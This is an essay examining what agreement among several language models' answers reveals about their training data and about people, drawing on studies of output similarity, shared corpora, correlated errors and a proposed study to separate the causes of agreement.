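A single model's description of its training text is unreliable, so people who want a summary of human social life often prompt several models and trust what the answers have in common. How much the answers agree depends on what we compare, because two answers can share an idea but almost no wording, or give the same verdict for different reasons.

The best-known evidence of similarity comes from open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

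Some answers matched word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto, though this is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Like Fortier and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues used an embedding program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

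similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each text's vector had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings use hundreds or thousands of numbers.

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers paired at random from their whole collection score 0.1 to 0.2. But the two answers in such a pair might be to unrelated requests, such as one for a blurb for an invented religion and one about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be more alike than that, whoever wrote them. In the current version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs only illustrate the scale and are "not a matched baseline".

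Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculated a fairer baseline from the original answers of 43 models. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas. The lowest averages that Jiang and colleagues found between models are therefore about what we would expect from answers with different ideas.

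Some real similarity remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of the pairs scored above 0.8, compared with between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs. But that test compared answers from the same model, so the gap is probably smaller between models. The different-idea pairs also consist entirely of models' answers, and a writing style common to all the models could have raised their scores.

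Jiang and colleagues also counted how many of the 25 models contributed to the 50 most similar answers to each request. The average was about eight. If every model wrote in its own way, all 50 answers would come from one model. If the model made no difference, 50 answers drawn at random from the 1,250 would include about 22 models, since each model would have only a 12% chance of being left out. By this measure, the models are closer to distinct than to interchangeable.

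The models did agree closely, though, when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of metaphors, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the images in 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% contained a river and only 3.3% involved weaving. A river also appeared in 80.5% of answers from 15 other models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how much models agree in general.

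The wording of the request also affects how closely models agree. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. When the prompt asked for startling imagery or for something other models wouldn't write, the share fell to about 35%, but more of the answers became hard to classify, so the size of the change is uncertain.

These results don't show that models are more alike than people are, because neither study has a human comparison. People, too, have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

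In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests: finding unusual uses for objects such as a fork, writing a chain of associated words, and listing ten unrelated words. These tests limit the effect of style because the answers are short and have a fixed format. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the researchers kept only one model from each of seven developers. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but people's answers still varied more.

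### Similar points in different words

Comparing two answers by their embeddings gives a single number, which can hide differences a reader would notice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures, including wording, grammar, length and layout. It used 279 requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, with at least 30 answers from each model to each request.

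For every measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model (D_intra), from different models (D_inter), and from random pairs drawn across all models and requests (D_random). They then combined the three:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model. It is 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the calculation is

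N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.91

BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, gives a very different result:

N = (0.992 − 0.939) / (0.992 − 0.837) = 0.053 / 0.155 ≈ 0.34

The table shows some of the other measures.

| What the measure compares | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
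| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Longest common series of words (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Short word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Whether the answer has headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| How the answer ends | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that different models' answers are similar in content but differ in wording. The models also tend to lay out, open and close their answers differently, so a reader might easily tell two models apart while getting much the same content from both.

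The high N for embeddings still depends partly on the random pairs, most of which answer different requests. Embeddings are very sensitive to topic, which makes the random distance large and pushes N towards 1. If we replaced the random distance of 0.895 with 0.3, roughly the distance implied by Schaeffer and colleagues' different-idea pairs, N would fall from 0.91 to 0.62. This only illustrates how much the choice of baseline matters, because the two studies used different embedding programs.

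Human readers also notice differences that embeddings miss. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers. Their ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with a sentence-by-sentence comparison. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, yet people gave it 3 out of 5 for similar meaning and 1 out of 5 for similar form.

### Are models growing more alike?

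Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. Among the measures that clearly changed, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that models from different providers were converging. When models had to think of unusual uses for objects, the average embedding distance between providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

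Both studies found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10% in Qiu and colleagues' study. Unlike the other study, Qiu and colleagues also measured sentence-by-sentence distance, which rose by 9.6% over the same period, and BLEU distance, which rose by 1.2%. Models increasingly gave answers with the same general meaning, but their specific points and wording became less similar.

Even the fall in embedding distance doesn't show that models' typical answers have converged. For cosine distances, the average distance between two models splits exactly into two parts:

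D_inter = D_intra + ½ |m₁ − m₂|²

Here D_intra is the average of the two models' own internal distances, and m₁ and m₂ are their average vectors, after scaling every answer's vector to length 1. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the distance between models is 0.176, of which 0.101 comes from variation within each model and 0.075 from the gap between their average answers. If each model's answers varied less, the distance between models would fall even if that gap stayed the same. Patel, Crossman and colleagues collected one answer per model for each prompt, so they can't separate variation within models from the gap between their average answers.

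### Verdicts and reasons

A moral judgement often has only two possible answers, so models will sometimes agree by chance. Researchers correct for this with statistics such as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and can account for how far apart their ratings are. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) gives a common rule of thumb that an alpha above 0.80 indicates strong agreement and one below 0.67 indicates low agreement.

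By these standards, models agree well with one another on moral verdicts, but so do people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases, such as whether an excuse for not doing a duty was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91.2% of the time (kappa 0.815), and the human annotators did so 88.1% of the time (kappa 0.755). Each model also matched the majority human verdict in 88 to 89% of cases.

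The models stood out much more in the reasons they gave. For some cases, Machidon and colleagues asked the annotators and models to choose from ten moral principles, including harm, justice and respect. They measured the overlap between two raters with the Jaccard index, which is the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. If one rater chose harm and respect and another chose harm and justice, the overlap would be one third. The table gives the average overlap, except in the last row, which shows how often raters agreed when each chose a single reason.

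| | Between the three models | Between people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why an action is wrong | 0.687 | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Which principles bear on an excuse | 0.478 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.648 |

The last column includes open models as well as the three commercial ones. The Jaccard index also depends on how many principles each rater tends to choose, which could explain some of the gap. Still, comparing only the verdicts would have missed most of the difference between models and people.

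Models also agree with one another more than people do when rating hateful comments. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), agreement, measured by alpha, was higher among nine models than among human raters on nine of ten questions. On whether a comment was respectful, alpha was 0.874 for the models and 0.810 for people. The gap was wider on whether a comment treated its target as having lower status (0.734 and 0.542). The models agreed less than people only on whether a comment called for genocide (0.547 and 0.640).

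*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports high average agreement among five frontier models, with an alpha of 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, but much lower agreement on hard cases than on easy ones. Models can also agree where people don't. In one part of *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), any two participants agreed only about half the time on which profile in a pair to choose, but all ten models favoured the same profile in each pair.

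### Classrooms, proverbs and the law

Models can differ greatly from people when the task requires expertise. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with one another than with trained experts' ratings. The models were also more likely than the experts to rate a lesson highly on other aspects if they rated it highly on one. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the halo effect.

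The experts watched videos of the lessons, whereas the models read transcripts. This alone would probably have lowered the models' agreement with the experts, because a transcript leaves out tone of voice and much of what the students are doing. Hardy and Kim also had a measure of how much each teacher's students learned. The ratings on which three models all agreed were often a worse guide to this learning than the full set of ratings, so at least in these lessons, agreement between models didn't make their ratings more trustworthy.

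*Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also agree about the point of a proverb. Four open models wrote roughly 13,000 short stories based on 414 proverbs in 15 languages. The average similarity between models' stories was 0.78 to 0.88. Changing the language of the proverb often changed the characters and events but kept the lesson. For "More haste, less speed", one story was about a job applicant who rushed and failed, and another about a café worker who succeeded by staying calm.

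These scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because each proverb supplied a moral for the story and the study has no stories by people or baseline of different interpretations. The scores also can't be compared directly with those in *Artificial Hivemind*, since different embedding programs can score the same pair of texts differently.

Legal judgements are easier to compare because the answers can be numbers. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models what would be reasonable in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. They also surveyed 500 people. About half answered the same questions, and the rest said what would be ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but the spread differed reliably on 20 questions, usually because the models' answers varied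 less. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, as if applying a fixed rule.

On some questions, the models' typical answer was also far from the human one. The median person thought a car manufacturer should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, but the median model answer was 5%. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, but the median model answer was 90 days. The models also disagreed with one another about detention more than people did. Half of the models' answers were at least 60 days from the model median, while half of people's answers were at least 8 days from the human median. So models don't always agree with one another more than people do, even when they differ from people in the same direction.

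### Counting what two lists share

Elicited summaries are usually lists, which can be compared by counting the items they share. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, written for the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for lists of 200 dates in world history. Matching events by date removed the need to judge whether two descriptions meant the same thing. For example, "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" refer to the same event but share almost no words.

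Kayser-Bril collected about 300 lists with more than 70,000 events. On average, two ChatGPT lists shared 18 of 100 events, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. Grok's lists differed slightly more from those of the other two models. For two lists of 100 events, these overlaps give Jaccard indexes of 0.10 (18/182) and 0.08 (14/186).

ChatGPT and Gemini had 14 events in common. ChatGPT repeated only 18 events when it answered the same request twice, so switching to Gemini reduced the overlap by less than a quarter. Lists written by people would show whether 14 is unusually high, but Kayser-Bril didn't collect any.

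The lists also left out many of the same things, which a count of shared events doesn't measure. They mentioned the fall of Rome (476) hundreds of times but never the fall of Angkor (1431) or the destruction of Benin City (1897). Religion and the history of art were almost absent.

The same count would work for themes in human social life, but it would require several lists from each model and independent coders to match the themes, and Hargadon's comparison had neither.

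## What does agreement reveal about training data and about model behaviour?

All six systems in Hargadon's experiment wrote that generosity builds reputation. Several causes could have led them to the same answer:

- People really do give partly for the sake of their reputation, and what they write reflects it.
- People often mention giving and reputation together, whatever their motives are.
- The models learned the same theory, such as costly signalling, from textbooks and articles.
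- The developers collected many of the same web pages.
- Some of the models learned from text that other models wrote.
- Different developers rewarded the same kind of answer.
- The prompt asked every model for hidden motives.

The agreement is evidence about people if the first explanation is correct, but only about what people write if the second is. Any of the other five could account for the agreement even if the claim is true of neither people nor texts.

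When models have trained on the same web pages, their agreement should count for less, though their answer may still be right. Suppose six students have read the same biography and all report that its subject was generous. Their agreement is good evidence that the book says so, but they should count as only one source on whether the subject really was generous.

### How much text do models share?

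Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the evidence comes from open models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the datasets behind several of them. OLMo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3, seven with Marin 8B and two large ones with Apertus 8B.

Datasets with different names can also contain the same pages, because many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Two independent teams built Turkish collections that have 9.19 billion tokens in common, according to *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025). An Arabic collection made from PDF files shared almost nothing with the Arabic web collections.

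How much two collections overlap depends on which one we start from. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that 58% of the Tamil text in C4, a well-known web collection, also appears in CulturaX, another collection, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4. A model trained on CulturaX would therefore have seen more than half of a C4 model's Tamil text, but not the reverse.

Exact copies are much rarer. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked for identical documents in open English collections. The largest overlaps among three or more collections covered less than 1% of any of them. This method misses a copy if a single character differs, so it understates how much the collections share.

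Models may not need the same pages to learn the same things, however. Ceron and colleagues chose three model families with no datasets in common: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each pretraining collection and used language models to find the political ones and label their stance on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The score for each issue was

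stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

where the terms are numbers of documents. Across the eight issues, the collections' scores had an average correlation of 0.96. Two developers could therefore gather separate pages and still train on much the same balance of opinion. Eight issues is a small sample, but the result suggests that "trained on different data" is a weak guarantee of independence.

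Ceron and colleagues also prompted the models for their stances, and found an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's stances and those in its training data. The corpora are too similar for this to show that each model reflects its own corpus in particular. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with those in its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's stances must correlate at 0.77 or more with the other corpus, even though the model was not trained on it.

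### Training on other models' answers

About one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. A developer who collects recent web pages will collect chatbots' opinions about human nature along with people's, unless a filter removes the chatbots' text.

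Developers also deliberately train models on other models' answers. Olmo 3's Think version, for example, was trained on worked answers from just two other models. If several developers use answers from the same popular assistant, their models may agree for that reason.

Outsiders can't always tell when two models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 71 models on one set of benchmarks and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The rate was 97% for two Llama models, one of them based on the other. It was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. These two may share a base model or training data, or one may have been trained on the other's answers. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to treat their answers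 as independent evidence.

The same study found that more accurate models share more of their errors. The leading assistants, which people are most likely to consult, may therefore be less independent of one another than weaker models are.

There is less evidence that similar rating practices cause agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It lists similar feedback training as one possible cause, along with overlapping data and similar architecture. However, sensible forecasters' errors will correlate even if they have nothing else in common, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

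Models can also agree without being trained on human ratings. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models an opening that sounded like an assistant, and all three most often described doubt as a shadow and language as a bridge. Their most common images for nostalgia were a time machine, a blanket and a ghost. Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI made these models separately, and none had been through preference training. But all three could have learned assistants' most common images from chatbot text on the web.

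### What are six matching answers worth?

The value of agreement depends on how independent the models are. Suppose a model names a theme with probability 0.9 if the theme is frequent in its training text, and 0.6 if it isn't. These numbers are only illustrative, but the second should be fairly high, because a model can name a theme after reading a little theory about it. Suppose also that, before asking, we think the theme is as likely to be frequent as not. By Bayes's rule, every independent model that names it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5:

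odds after n independent models = 1.5ⁿ

Agreement among six independent models raises the odds to about 11.4, a probability of 0.92. If the six are copies of one model, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence, so the odds rise to 1.5, a probability of 0.60.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would be equally informative:

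effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For Kohli's nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. For six models with the same correlation, it gives about 2.0. Adding more models would hardly help, because with φ at 0.391 there cannot be more than 2.6 effective votes. In the example about themes, two independent votes would raise the probability to 0.69, much closer to the result for six copies than to that for six independent models. This is only a rough guide, since judging pairs of sentences is very different from naming themes.

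Different models still provide more information than one model asked repeatedly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between answers from the same model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between families. On a set of competition mathematics problems, panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher than a single model sampled the same number of times.

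On Kohli's task, unanimous answers were more likely to be right. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while the majority verdict was right 72% of the time overall. Unanimity would have been much more informative with independent models, which would almost never all be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that agreement across model families "is itself not evidence of correctness", although all four models in its small exploratory test gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions.

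The prompt can weaken the evidence from agreement more than any lack of independence among the models. Suppose it hints so strongly at a theme that a model would name it with probability 0.85 even if it were rare. Agreement among six fully independent models would then raise the probability that the theme is common only from 0.50 to 0.58. If the hint made a model name the theme with probability 0.9 whether it was common or rare, agreement among even a thousand models would leave that probability at 0.50.

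### What agreement does predict

Agreement is much better evidence about assistants than about their training text. If all six assistants we have asked named a theme, and we had no idea beforehand how often assistants name it, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of (6 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 0.875, of naming it too. This assumes that the next assistant is the same sort of system and receives the same prompt. The prediction doesn't depend on why the six agree. It will still tend to be right if all six and the next assistant learned the theme from one popular chatbot.

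In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) took 120 web documents in which people had highlighted sentences for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each document by importance. They compared the top fifth of each model's ranking with equally large samples of readers' highlights. Two people may both choose an early sentence simply because it is early, so the researchers subtracted the overlap expected from position and length alone.

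In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model made 14 choices. Two readers shared about 4.1 choices, 0.6 more than expected. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about 8.7, 2.8 more than expected. Those two models agree unusually closely, as the median excess across all pairs of models was 9.3% of the choices, compared with 4% for readers.

The researchers then made predictions about four models released after the main analysis. As predicted, none of the four agreed with readers detectably more than another reader would. Their median agreement with the leading models in the original panel was 22.4%, so one model's choices were a much better guide to another model's choices than to a reader's.

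Part of this gap comes from the task, since the models were following an instruction and the readers weren't. The selection procedure also contributed. When the models' sentences were selected in the same way as the readers', the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 differed from the readers' by about 8 percentage points, down from about 16. Both researchers work for Glasp, whose highlighting platform supplied the data. Even so, the results fit the view that agreement between assistants mainly predicts what another assistant will do.

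Such agreement doesn't establish how often a theme occurs in the training text, and it says even less about people.

### Omissions and refusals

If naming a theme is evidence that it is frequent, omitting it is evidence that it isn't. In the example, a model omits a frequent theme with probability 0.1 and a rare one with probability 0.4, so each independent omission divides the odds that the theme is frequent by four. The probability that it is frequent is 0.92 if all six models name it, but 0.65 if one of them leaves it out. If only one model names it, the theme is almost certainly rare. Hargadon's post instead treated themes that only one model named as that model's special insight.

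Real omissions are weaker evidence than this, because a list of eight to ten patterns has no room for most of the themes in human writing. If a model omitted a frequent theme 70% of the time and a rare one 80% of the time, one omission would lower the probability that the theme is frequent only from 0.50 to 0.47. A single list is also a poor guide to what a model usually produces. In Kayser-Bril's test, two ChatGPT lists of historical events had only 18 of every 100 events in common. Anyone interpreting a missing theme should first prompt the same model many times.

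Models' answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to their pretraining text. Even within a single base model, the most common metaphor can change with the prompt. A difference between two assistants' lists may therefore come from their pretraining text, their post-training or chance.

A refusal is evidence about a model's training text only if some texts make refusal more likely than others. DeepSeek declined Hargadon's request, but a developer can train a model to avoid a subject whatever its pretraining text contains. The refusal is some evidence that DeepSeek will decline similar requests, though this may depend on the wording, since a one-sentence personality description greatly reduced gpt-oss-120B's refusals in Bose's experiment.

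### Counting themes in the training text

The most direct way to learn how often a theme occurs in training data is to count it, which is possible with open corpora such as OLMo's. Agreement between models can't replace this count, because Fortier and colleagues found that corpus frequency alone did not predict agreement. Their analysis was preliminary, and they report it without figures.

Researchers can count exact phrases in training text with a search tool such as Infini-gram. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) used it for several open models but reports that Infini-gram had no query interface for OLMo 3. But a theme has no fixed wording, so researchers have to sample documents and judge each one.

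Ceron and colleagues' study is a good template. Two people labelled 200 documents, and their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection. The researchers checked a language model against these labels before using it on the larger sample. On average, 77% of the stances it reported were correct, and it found 88% of those present.

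Themes such as "generosity builds reputation" will probably be harder to label than support for a policy. They may also be rare, in which case false positives can outnumber real cases. If the theme appears in one document in a thousand, and the classifier finds 88% of the real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the other documents, only about 8% of the documents it flags will contain the theme. It would be better to collect passages about gifts first, then count how many name the giver or mention thanks and honours. This would also separate how often people write about gifts from how they write about them.

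### Inferring a corpus without asking

When the training text isn't public, researchers can sometimes estimate its contents from the model's output. One method is free generation, in which the model writes without a prompt. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) gave base models only the marker that opens a document. With no text to continue, a base model tends to write the kinds of documents that were common in its training text. The researchers collected 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model and used a classifier to sort them into broad types.

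The method was checked on models trained on three open corpora. The table shows the correlation between each type's share of the training text and its share of the generated text.

| Type of text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.916 |
| Reference works | 0.832 |
| Academic writing | 0.824 |
| Code | 0.679 |
| Books | 0.374 |

The method works well for web pages and poorly for books. Even the high correlations need some caution, because many of the models shared a corpus, leaving only three mixtures of text to compare. A high correlation means that models trained on more web text produce more of it, not that the percentages match.

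Liu and colleagues did not test themes, and some finer features carried over less well. The correlation was 0.69 for conjunction frequency but only 0.21 for text length. Studying rare themes would also require very large samples. If one generated text in 500 were about a gift, 10,000 texts would include only about 20 examples. The method also needs a base model, which the makers of leading commercial assistants generally don't release.

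A different method looks for traces of frequency inside the model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* studied factual relations, such as the one between John Lennon and the Beatles. A model represents each name as a list of numbers. For some relations, a simple formula closely approximates how the model gets from one name to the other:

object ≈ W × subject + b

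W and b are the same for every pair in the relation, so they should also map another singer to the right band. The formula tends to work better for relations whose names often appear together in the training text. The researchers therefore trained a program to use how well the formula worked to estimate how often a name had appeared.

For relations left out of the program's training, about 70% of its estimates for OLMo were within a factor of ten of the true count. For GPT-J, a model with different training text, the same program's figure was 65%, compared with 31% for guessing the average. The reverse test, from GPT-J to OLMo, was less successful, at 49% compared with 41% for guessing the average.

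Individual estimates can be far off. For GPT-J, the program estimated that "Princess Diana" appeared 5,826 times when it started from Prince William and 131 times when it started from Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094. The program also did barely better than guessing when it estimated how often two names appeared together. That task is closer to what a theme requires, because a theme such as "generosity builds reputation" is an association between ideas. The study left these looser associations for later work. The method also requires access to the model's parameters.

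Trying to make a model recite its training text wouldn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues found that the share of passages a model could recite differed by up to a hundredfold between model families, so a model's failure to recite a passage is poor evidence that the passage was absent from its training data.

### Changing the prompt, the training and the text

The easiest way to find out how much of the agreement comes from the wording of the question is to compare prompts. Researchers could ask the same models to identify recurring patterns, first using neutral wording, then Hargadon's evolutionary framework, then a rival theory, such as the idea that people hide their kindness behind selfish reasons. A theme that appears under all three prompts is less likely to come from the framework. Examples in a prompt can influence answers just as a theory can. When Fortier and colleagues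 gave base models metaphors about tides, storms and droughts, the models' own metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog.

Researchers can find the effect of post-training by comparing checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different stages of training. The base model needs a text to continue, such as the opening of a news report about a donation. Later checkpoints should continue the same openings, so that only the training differs.

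Human coders should then decide which answers express the same theme, using written definitions, with the answers shuffled and the names of the models and prompts removed. A coder who knows that a theme appeared in five models' answers may be inclined to find it in the sixth model's answer.

Comparing models trained on different text is the strongest test of where their agreement comes from, provided the text differs enough. Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that another web collection may not. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a more promising source, a large open collection that goes well beyond web crawls. Less than 2% of pages from the top 1,000 websites in FineWeb, a popular web dataset, overlapped with it.

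Training a model only on text from before the 1970s, when researchers developed costly signalling theory, would help to separate the influence of theory from that of ordinary writing. If the model still linked generosity to reputation, it must have learned the link from something other than that theory. It might have learned it from letters and obituaries, but it could also have learned it from an older theorist such as La Rochefoucauld, who attributed people's virtues to self-love in the seventeenth century.

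### A study that could separate the causes

A full study could combine these tests, starting with 30 themes: ten from existing elicited summaries, ten that claim the opposite, and ten for which researchers have no published theory. At least half of the themes should be twice as common in one corpus as in another.

The study would need three open models of about 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2 was trained mostly on recent web text, and Pythia on the Pile, a 2020 collection that predates ChatGPT. The researchers would have to train the third themselves on Common Corpus, which would be the most expensive part. All three would then receive the same 1,000 or so example answers, written by people to avoid introducing another assistant's habits. Six commercial assistants would bring the total to nine models.

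For each theme, the researchers would collect 1,000 relevant passages from each of the three corpora. Two people would label 100 of them, and a classifier checked against their labels would label the rest. With 1,000 passages, the margin of error from sampling is at most about 3 percentage points, though classifier mistakes would add further error.

Each model would answer the neutral, evolutionary and rival-theory prompts 50 times, giving 1,350 lists, and 150 people would answer one prompt each, bringing the total to 1,500. At three minutes a list, two coders would need about 75 hours each. The researchers would also collect 200 continuations per theme from OLMo 2 at every stage of its training. For ten of the themes, they would need evidence of what people actually do, such as how many donors stay anonymous when a charity offers the option.

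The main analysis would compare OLMo 2 with the Common Corpus model. For each theme, the researchers would subtract one model's rate of naming it from the other's, and do the same with the theme's frequency in the two corpora. If models name the themes that are common in their own training data, the two sets of differences should correlate. With 30 themes, a correlation above about 0.36 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The table shows the result expected from each cause of agreement.

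| Cause of agreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A pattern in human life | Models name themes that match what people do, even where writing gives a different impression |
| A pattern in writing | Differences between the two models follow differences between their corpora, including for themes without a theory |
| A shared theoretical literature | Models agree on themes with a published theory and much less on the others |
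| Overlapping web corpora | OLMo 2 agrees with the commercial assistants more than the Common Corpus model does, even on themes equally common in both corpora |
| Training on other models' outputs | Pythia agrees with current assistants less than OLMo 2 does, especially on distinctive wording |
| Similar rating practices | OLMo 2's continuations move towards the assistants' favourite themes during preference training |
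| The shared prompt | A change of theory changes the themes that all the models name, and probably those that people name |

More than one of these results could appear, since the causes can work together. Some comparisons would be imperfect. Pythia, for example, is older and weaker than OLMo 2, so it might agree less with current assistants only because it writes worse lists. Training a new model on OLMo 2's corpus with the chatbot text removed would be a cleaner test, if a detector could find that text reliably.

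How people behave and what they write would be the hardest causes of agreement to separate, because the two are usually related. The most useful themes are those where they are known to differ. For instance, a model that named conformity as the usual response in Asch's experiment would be following published accounts of it, since most of the answers were independent of the majority.

Anyone with access to the six assistants could run just the prompt comparison, which would require 900 answers and no open models. It would show how many of the shared themes disappear when the assistants are no longer asked for hidden motives.
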